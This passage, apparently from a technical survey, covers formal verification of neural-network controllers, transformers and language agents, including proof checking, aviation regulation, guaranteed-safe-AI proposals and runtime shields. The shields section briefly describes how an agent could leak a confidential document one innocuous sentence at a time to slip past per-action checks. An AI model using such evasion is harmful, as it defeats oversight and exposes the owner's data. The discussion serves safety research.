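Sometimes the proof is about a substitute for the real system. One set of problems in the competition is based on database indexes that use a tree of small networks. Verifiers could not easily handle the step that chooses between these networks, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree. A proof about the larger network does not apply to the original tree. In another set, about power grids, the proposers note that the input changes they allow do not exactly match physical laws.

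Errors in the plant model, such as dry-road braking figures for a car on a wet road, are harder to find because the file can be flawless. Engineers can record the real system and check that each new state lies within the range that the model and its disturbance term allow. A single state outside that range refutes the model, though finding none doesn't prove it right. Testing the solver on a controller known to be unsafe also helps. If the solver proves that controller safe, the specification or the solver is at fault.

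### Proofs that a small program can check

Checking a solver's proofs protects against its bugs better than testing the solver does. The solver can record the steps of each proof for a much simpler program to check, so readers need to trust only the checker.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proof production to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Their method relies on Farkas' lemma, which implies that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by suitable numbers and add them to get an obvious contradiction.

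In the two-unit example, the solver searches for a violation y ≥ 2.5. When both units are on, y = 2x₁ and x₁ ≤ 1. Doubling the inequality gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, so y ≤ 2. Together with y ≥ 2.5, this gives 2.5 ≤ 2, which is false. The solver may have needed a long search to find the multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply, add and compare.

A complete proof is a tree of cases. The checker confirms two things:

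1. Every split includes both possibilities, on and off, so that no case is missing.
2. In every finished case, the multipliers lead to a contradiction.

It also has to check any bounds the solver deduced, such as the limits −2 and 2 on a unit's input, since an error in them would invalidate everything that follows.

Isac and colleagues produced proofs in almost all cases on ACAS Xu and reported only minimal overhead. But Zhou and colleagues point out that the method is specific to Marabou's simplex-based reasoning, so it cannot check the answers of most other verifiers.

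Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, designed a proof format that different verifiers can share. Each proof records the tree of activation patterns that the solver ruled out, but not how it ruled them out, so the checker must confirm that each pattern can be ruled out. This keeps the file small and makes the format easy to support, but gives the checker more work. In tests on 400 problems with 16 networks, the checker was much faster than earlier methods.

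Proof size remains the main obstacle. If a proof stored a hundred 8-byte multipliers for each of the 1.1 billion cases in the planar quadrotor query, it would fill 880 gigabytes. Omitting the multipliers saves this space, but the checker then has to redo the reasoning for every case. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes shrinking the problem. The solver proves the property for a smaller, simplified network and separately proves that the simplification covers everything the original can do.

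The checker is a program too, and Marabou's was written in C++ with ordinary rounded arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) rewrote it in a proof assistant, which let them use exact arithmetic and prove the checker correct.

Proof assistants can also connect a solver's answer to the plant's behaviour over time, as Vancomycert does for drug doses. The solver's queries and the proof must then refer to the same property. Vehicle, a language by Daggitt and colleagues, addresses this by translating one specification into both solver queries and a statement for the proof assistant. But if the proof assistant accepts the solver's answer as an assumption, the whole argument is only as reliable as the solver.

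A checked proof still applies to real-number arithmetic unless the query models rounding, and any error in the specification carries over to it. The competition does not yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

### What aviation regulators accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) already accepts formal proofs for conventional aircraft software. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to the industry standard DO-178C, lets proofs replace some tests. The applicant must show that the method is sound, and some testing on the target computer remains necessary. If a tool replaces a required check and nobody verifies its output, the tool must be qualified, which is demanding for a large solver that changes every few months. A proof checker could make this easier, because only the small checker would need to be qualified.

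But DO-178C depends on developers tracing each piece of code to a written requirement, which nobody can do for an individual weight in a trained network. EASA therefore developed separate guidance, which it calls learning assurance. In its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, EASA asks for evidence about the training data, the training process, the trained model and, separately, the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware, where the rounding problem would arise. Formal methods could supply some of this evidence, mainly on whether small input changes cause large output changes.

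EASA and Collins Aerospace (2023) examined this use in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, using a network that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings to help airlines schedule maintenance. Collins Aerospace contributed similar networks to the verification competition. Some queries require the estimate to stay within a set limit when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5 to 40 per cent. Others require it to move in the right direction as an input changes, or to stay in an expected range under given conditions. In 2026, seven tools decided all 62 queries, proving 45 and refuting 17. Size is no longer the obstacle to verifying such networks, but they advise maintenance staff and do not control the aircraft.

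EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, and took comments into February 2026. Applicants can rely on it only once EASA adopts it. In all these documents, a solver's proof is only one of several pieces of evidence needed for approval. The 2024 guidance covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, and leaves controllers trained by reinforcement learning to later work.

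## From small controllers to agents with images, memory and language

The networks in the 2026 closed-loop benchmarks had at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. Each input had a clear meaning, such as a speed or an angle, and equations described how it would change after an action. There are no such equations for the camera images a robot steers by, or for most of what an assistant that answers e-mails affects.

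### Cameras and learned image generators

A plant model can give an aircraft's next position, but a camera-based controller takes the next image as its input. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established way to model the range of real-world images a system might encounter. Even specifying the input set is hard, because nobody has a formula for all the arrangements of pixels that look like a runway, whereas an engineer can write a position limit such as "within 10 metres of the centre line" as a range.

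Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, found a way around this for a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. The software reduces each picture from a wing camera to 8 × 16 grey pixels. A network uses these 128 numbers to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A fixed formula, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, then gives the steering angle.

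The researchers replaced the camera with another network:

1. They took 10,000 images from a flight simulator and trained a generator to produce a plausible image for any given p and θ. The generator also reads two extra numbers, which represent variation that p and θ don't determine, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.
2. They trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 units to imitate this generator, because most verifiers cannot handle the original's architecture.
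3. They connected the ReLU generator to the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128.
4. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier based on zonotopes and input splitting bounded the steering angle for all values of the two extra numbers.
5. From these bounds they computed which cells the aircraft could reach next.

The analysis proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The undecided cells were near the edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards. At 30 degrees off course the aircraft moves sideways at 2.5 metres per second, so it leaves the runway in 0.4 seconds if it starts a metre inside the edge.

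When the aircraft started within 10 degrees of the right heading, the enclosure shrank to a small region near the centre line. The enclosure stopped changing after 16 seconds, so the step-by-step calculation proved, without a certificate function, that the aircraft stays in that region at every later step.

These results hold only for images that the generator can produce. To see how much that leaves out, Katz, Corso and colleagues computed the closest image the generator could produce to each training image. The pairs look much alike, but the proof does not cover a real image that differs even slightly from every generated one. Proving the property for all images within some distance of a generated one would help, but they left this for future work.

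The training images also came from a single 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, in one kind of weather and at one time of day. The generator often produced flawed images when the extra numbers were near the ends of their range, so the researchers cut that range from ±1 to ±0.8. This was sensible, but it makes the proof's input set depend on someone's judgement about which generated images look right.

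### Memory, chance and other agents

When a cyclist disappears behind a lorry, a controller that receives only the current image has no record of the cyclist. Recurrent networks address this with a hidden state, a list of numbers that they update at every step to summarise past observations. A verification query then has to cover the possible hidden states as well as the possible observations.

The difficulty is working out which hidden states are possible, which Marzari and colleagues describe as an open problem. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state always add up to 1. A verifier that stores only their ranges, 0 to 1 each, must also allow for both being 0, and it may report a violation that no real history could cause. Most tools unroll the network over a fixed number of steps and let the inputs vary within limits. Other methods replace the hidden state with a finite set of abstract states,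 or assume that the plant's dynamics are known. The computation these methods need can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden state or the length of the horizon.

Randomness causes a different problem. Many policies sample actions from computed probabilities, and usually every action has a nonzero probability, which makes the claim "this policy never drives forward into an obstacle" false for those policies. A useful claim has to limit the probability of an accident over the whole run, because small risks add up. A policy that makes ten decisions a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being fatal, has a 58 per cent chance of at least one fatal action within a day.

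Methods for bounding such probabilities exist for systems that can be described as a set of states with known transition probabilities. The verifier combines this description with an automaton that tracks the property, and the result can be exponentially larger than the original system. Marzari and colleagues list rare events over long horizons as an unsolved problem, because worst-case methods either miss or exaggerate them. In their comparison of tools, the only formal method that covers more than one step is a Lyapunov method.

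The number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. For a cooperating team in which each agent acts on its own observations, Marzari and colleagues propose checking every agent separately and counting the team as unsafe if any agent can break the rule. These checks can run in parallel, but it is unclear when they are enough to establish that the team is safe. Two robots may each obey the rule "enter the doorway only if it is empty" and still collide by entering at the same moment. If the other agents are opponents, verification must also cover their best strategies.

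### Transformers are not piecewise linear

Language models and a growing number of policies are transformers. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In each layer, a step called attention sets how much each token draws on every other token. It multiplies numbers computed from one token by numbers computed from the other, adds the products to get a score, and turns the scores into weights with softmax, an exponential function.

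Each product is curved because both of its factors depend on the input, and softmax is curved too. Fixing the on-off state of every ReLU unit therefore no longer makes the network linear, so the exact methods for ReLU networks do not apply. A verifier has to bound each product above and below with planes.

For x and y between −1 and 1, the product xy is at most x − y + 1 and also at most y − x + 1. At x = 1 and y = −1, where the product is −1, the first bound gives 3 and the second is exact. At the opposite corner, the reverse is true. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses the smaller of the two bounds. Since the smaller of a and b is a − ReLU(a − b), the verifier can treat it as an extra ReLU unit and tune its relaxation with methods developed for ordinary networks. On 1,400 queries about ten small models that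 classify the sentiment of a text, this gave tighter results in most cases but took more computing time.

Verified transformers are still tiny. The competition's two vision transformers have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 queries about them. ACT reported proving all 200, but that result is in doubt. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, over 1,600 times as many as the larger vision transformer. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion, or 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer.

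Parameter count is only part of the explanation. Alpha-beta-CROWN decided every competition query about VGG16, an image classifier slightly larger than GPT-2. Memory is one practical limit, because standard programs keep all the weights and relaxation coefficients on a single graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts alpha-beta-CROWN's bounding library to spread them over several processors. This makes room for larger networks but does not tighten the bounds.

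Two recent studies reached GPT-2, each with a serious restriction. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether the whole model's most likely next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input change slightly. The method relies on a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, some certificates were false. Raising it to 2 left no false certificates in the 450 cases tested on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but reduced the share of cases certified at one size of change from 54 to 40 per cent. Because the multiplier was chosen by testing, the method is not a sound verifier in the sense used for ReLU networks. Even if the 450 cases were independent, the results would be compatible with one false certificate in every 150.

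*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines whether the simplified networks used to interpret a language model still match it when words in a sentence change. For each word, Ladner and Althoff took the region spanned by the representations of its synonyms. They then joined part of a layer and its simplified substitute into one network that computes the difference between their outputs, and used a verifier to bound this difference. The bounds are sound, but they cover one layer at a time.

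To connect the layers, each layer's outputs would have to stay inside the input set assumed for the next. Enclosures become too loose after many layers, so Ladner and Althoff built each layer's input set from sampled sentences. These sets are too small to meet this requirement, by a factor of about five at GPT-2's sixth layer, so the layer results do not combine into a proof about the whole model.

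They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21 per cent of cases. For many sentences, then, a perfect verifier would show that synonyms do change the prediction. Larger models may be more stable, but verification can only confirm stability that a model already has.

### What would the query be?

An exact verifier for transformers of any size would still need a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. For the car approaching a wall, both can be written on one line. For an assistant told to "tidy up the project folder, but don't delete anything important", the inputs include every possible folder and every message or web page the assistant might read while working, and the condition depends on what its owner considers important.

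GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, far too many to check one by one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. A proof is feasible only if the input set has a compact formal description, such as a grammar. The inputs to a model that reads forms with fixed fields may have such a description, but "all polite requests" does not.

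Verifiers for language models usually check a range of small changes to the numbers that represent each token. But most points in that range do not correspond to any text, and a sentence with the same meaning may lie far outside it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that adequate mathematical models of tokens and of changes in meaning do not exist yet. It nevertheless predicts that solvers will become able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

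A global limit on how much a change in the input can change the output would remove the need to describe the input set, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this approach does not suit language models. The limits multiply across layers, so if each of 12 layers can double a change, the guaranteed limit for the whole network is a factor of 4,096. Training a model to keep this factor low also prevents the sharp attention to a single token that many tasks require.

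A language agent also acts in a closed loop. Each token it writes becomes part of its next input, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 steps even before anything outside the model reacts. Its plant, the system it acts on, may include file systems, other companies' websites and people, and nobody has equations that determine how people will respond.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to supply the missing parts. Their programme has three components:

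- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model, in a form that others can check.

This is a closed-loop query in which the plant includes whatever part of the world matters, and the guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. Vancomycert, the verified drug-dosing network, is a small example. Its plant model is one compartment of blood, and its specification is a maximum drug concentration.

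Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification will not give strong guarantees about the dangers people worry about most. A proof concerns symbols in a model, and the model may be wrong. Physical models of living cells or human societies are far too crude to support a proof that an action will not cause a catastrophe, and nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Dickson doubts that progress in AI will remove these obstacles in time. He adds that, unlike a mathematical proof, a proof about a physical machine is not portable, because someone has to keep inspecting the machine to check that it still matches the proof.

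The programme's supporters can accept that every guarantee is relative to a model. The proof that a bridge will carry a given load is also relative to a model, and such proofs still make bridges safer. A world model can support a guarantee without predicting exactly what will happen, as long as it includes everything that can happen. Like whiRL's transition rules, it may also include some things that can't. A monitor can check observations against the model and switch the agent off when one falls outside it.

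These replies work well for narrow domains but badly for general agents. If a model includes everything a person might do after reading an e-mail, it includes disastrous reactions, so the verifier could not approve any e-mail. A tighter model would allow some e-mails, but the guarantee would then depend on a psychological theory that may be false. Switching the agent off after the first surprising observation is too late if that observation is the harm itself.

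Dickson's doubts about help from AI have held up less well. AI systems now write formal proofs that would have taken experts years, so the verifier is the least uncertain of the three components. But those proofs are about mathematics and software, where definitions are exact. They are not evidence that AI can write a world model accurate enough for a proof about human society.

### Checking actions, estimating risk and proving code

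One alternative is to leave the agent unverified and check each action before it takes effect. In the example of the car and the wall, a small program could let the agent choose any deceleration as long as the car would still have room to stop after the next step, and brake fully otherwise. The car never hits the wall if it starts with enough room, the dry-road model is right and the brakes work. The proof of this concerns only the small program and the plant, so it holds whether the agent has 300 units or a trillion parameters.

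This is a safety filter, or shield. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated shields mainly in small, discrete reinforcement learning problems. If the shield's rule is a learned barrier function, someone has to verify that function too, and the usual size limits apply. The shield also needs a safe fallback action, which for an aircraft in flight cannot be stopping.

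For a language agent, a shield can enforce any rule that a program can evaluate, such as "write only to this folder" or "spend at most 100 euros", but not a rule like "don't mislead anyone". Rules about single actions also miss harm caused by a combination of actions. For example, an agent could send out a confidential document one harmless-looking sentence at a time, unless the rule takes earlier messages into account.

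*AGDecode* (2026) applies the idea to code, checking a program for safety while a language model writes it. Checking after each statement is more practical than checking after every token, which is sometimes too slow. Because each check covers the whole program so far, the tool can let the model continue when a check runs out of time, then go back if a later check finds a fault. If the last check runs out of time, the program's safety is undecided and it should not be run.

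Statistical methods can scale to larger networks, but they give up certainty. The tool described in *NNV3* (2026) can train a simpler network to approximate the one being verified, then measure the approximation's errors on a separate set of inputs. If it measures 999 errors, the chance that the error on a new input exceeds all of them is at most one in 1,000. This holds for a network of any size, but only if the new input comes from the same distribution as the others. That condition fails if a controller steers itself into unfamiliar states or if someone deliberately searches for a bad input.

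Sampling can also quickly find where a policy fails. In a comparison by Marzari and colleagues, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs that lead to unsafe outputs in VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance network. A sampling method mapped 90.5 per cent of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 per cent. Such a map is good enough to guide retraining, but it can't prove safety because it misses nearly a tenth of the unsafe inputs.

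When an agent produces software, the proof can be about the software itself. Code has an exact meaning, and a proof about it can be checked regardless of who wrote the code or why. The main obstacle has been labour. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years. AI systems that write formal proofs could do much of that work.

Such a proof usually establishes something narrower than "this software is safe". For example, it might show that a single-threaded program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That would not cover longer inputs, multithreaded programs or code that does the wrong thing without crashing. Someone also has to check that the formal statements express what users need, especially if the model that wrote the proofs also wrote the statements.

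The same approach could produce controllers. A large model could design a small ReLU controller for a drone, along with a barrier function and a proof that the one-step conditions hold. Engineers would then need to trust the proof checker and the plant model, but not the large model. This works only if a small controller can do the job, which excludes tasks that require the large model's judgement at every step.
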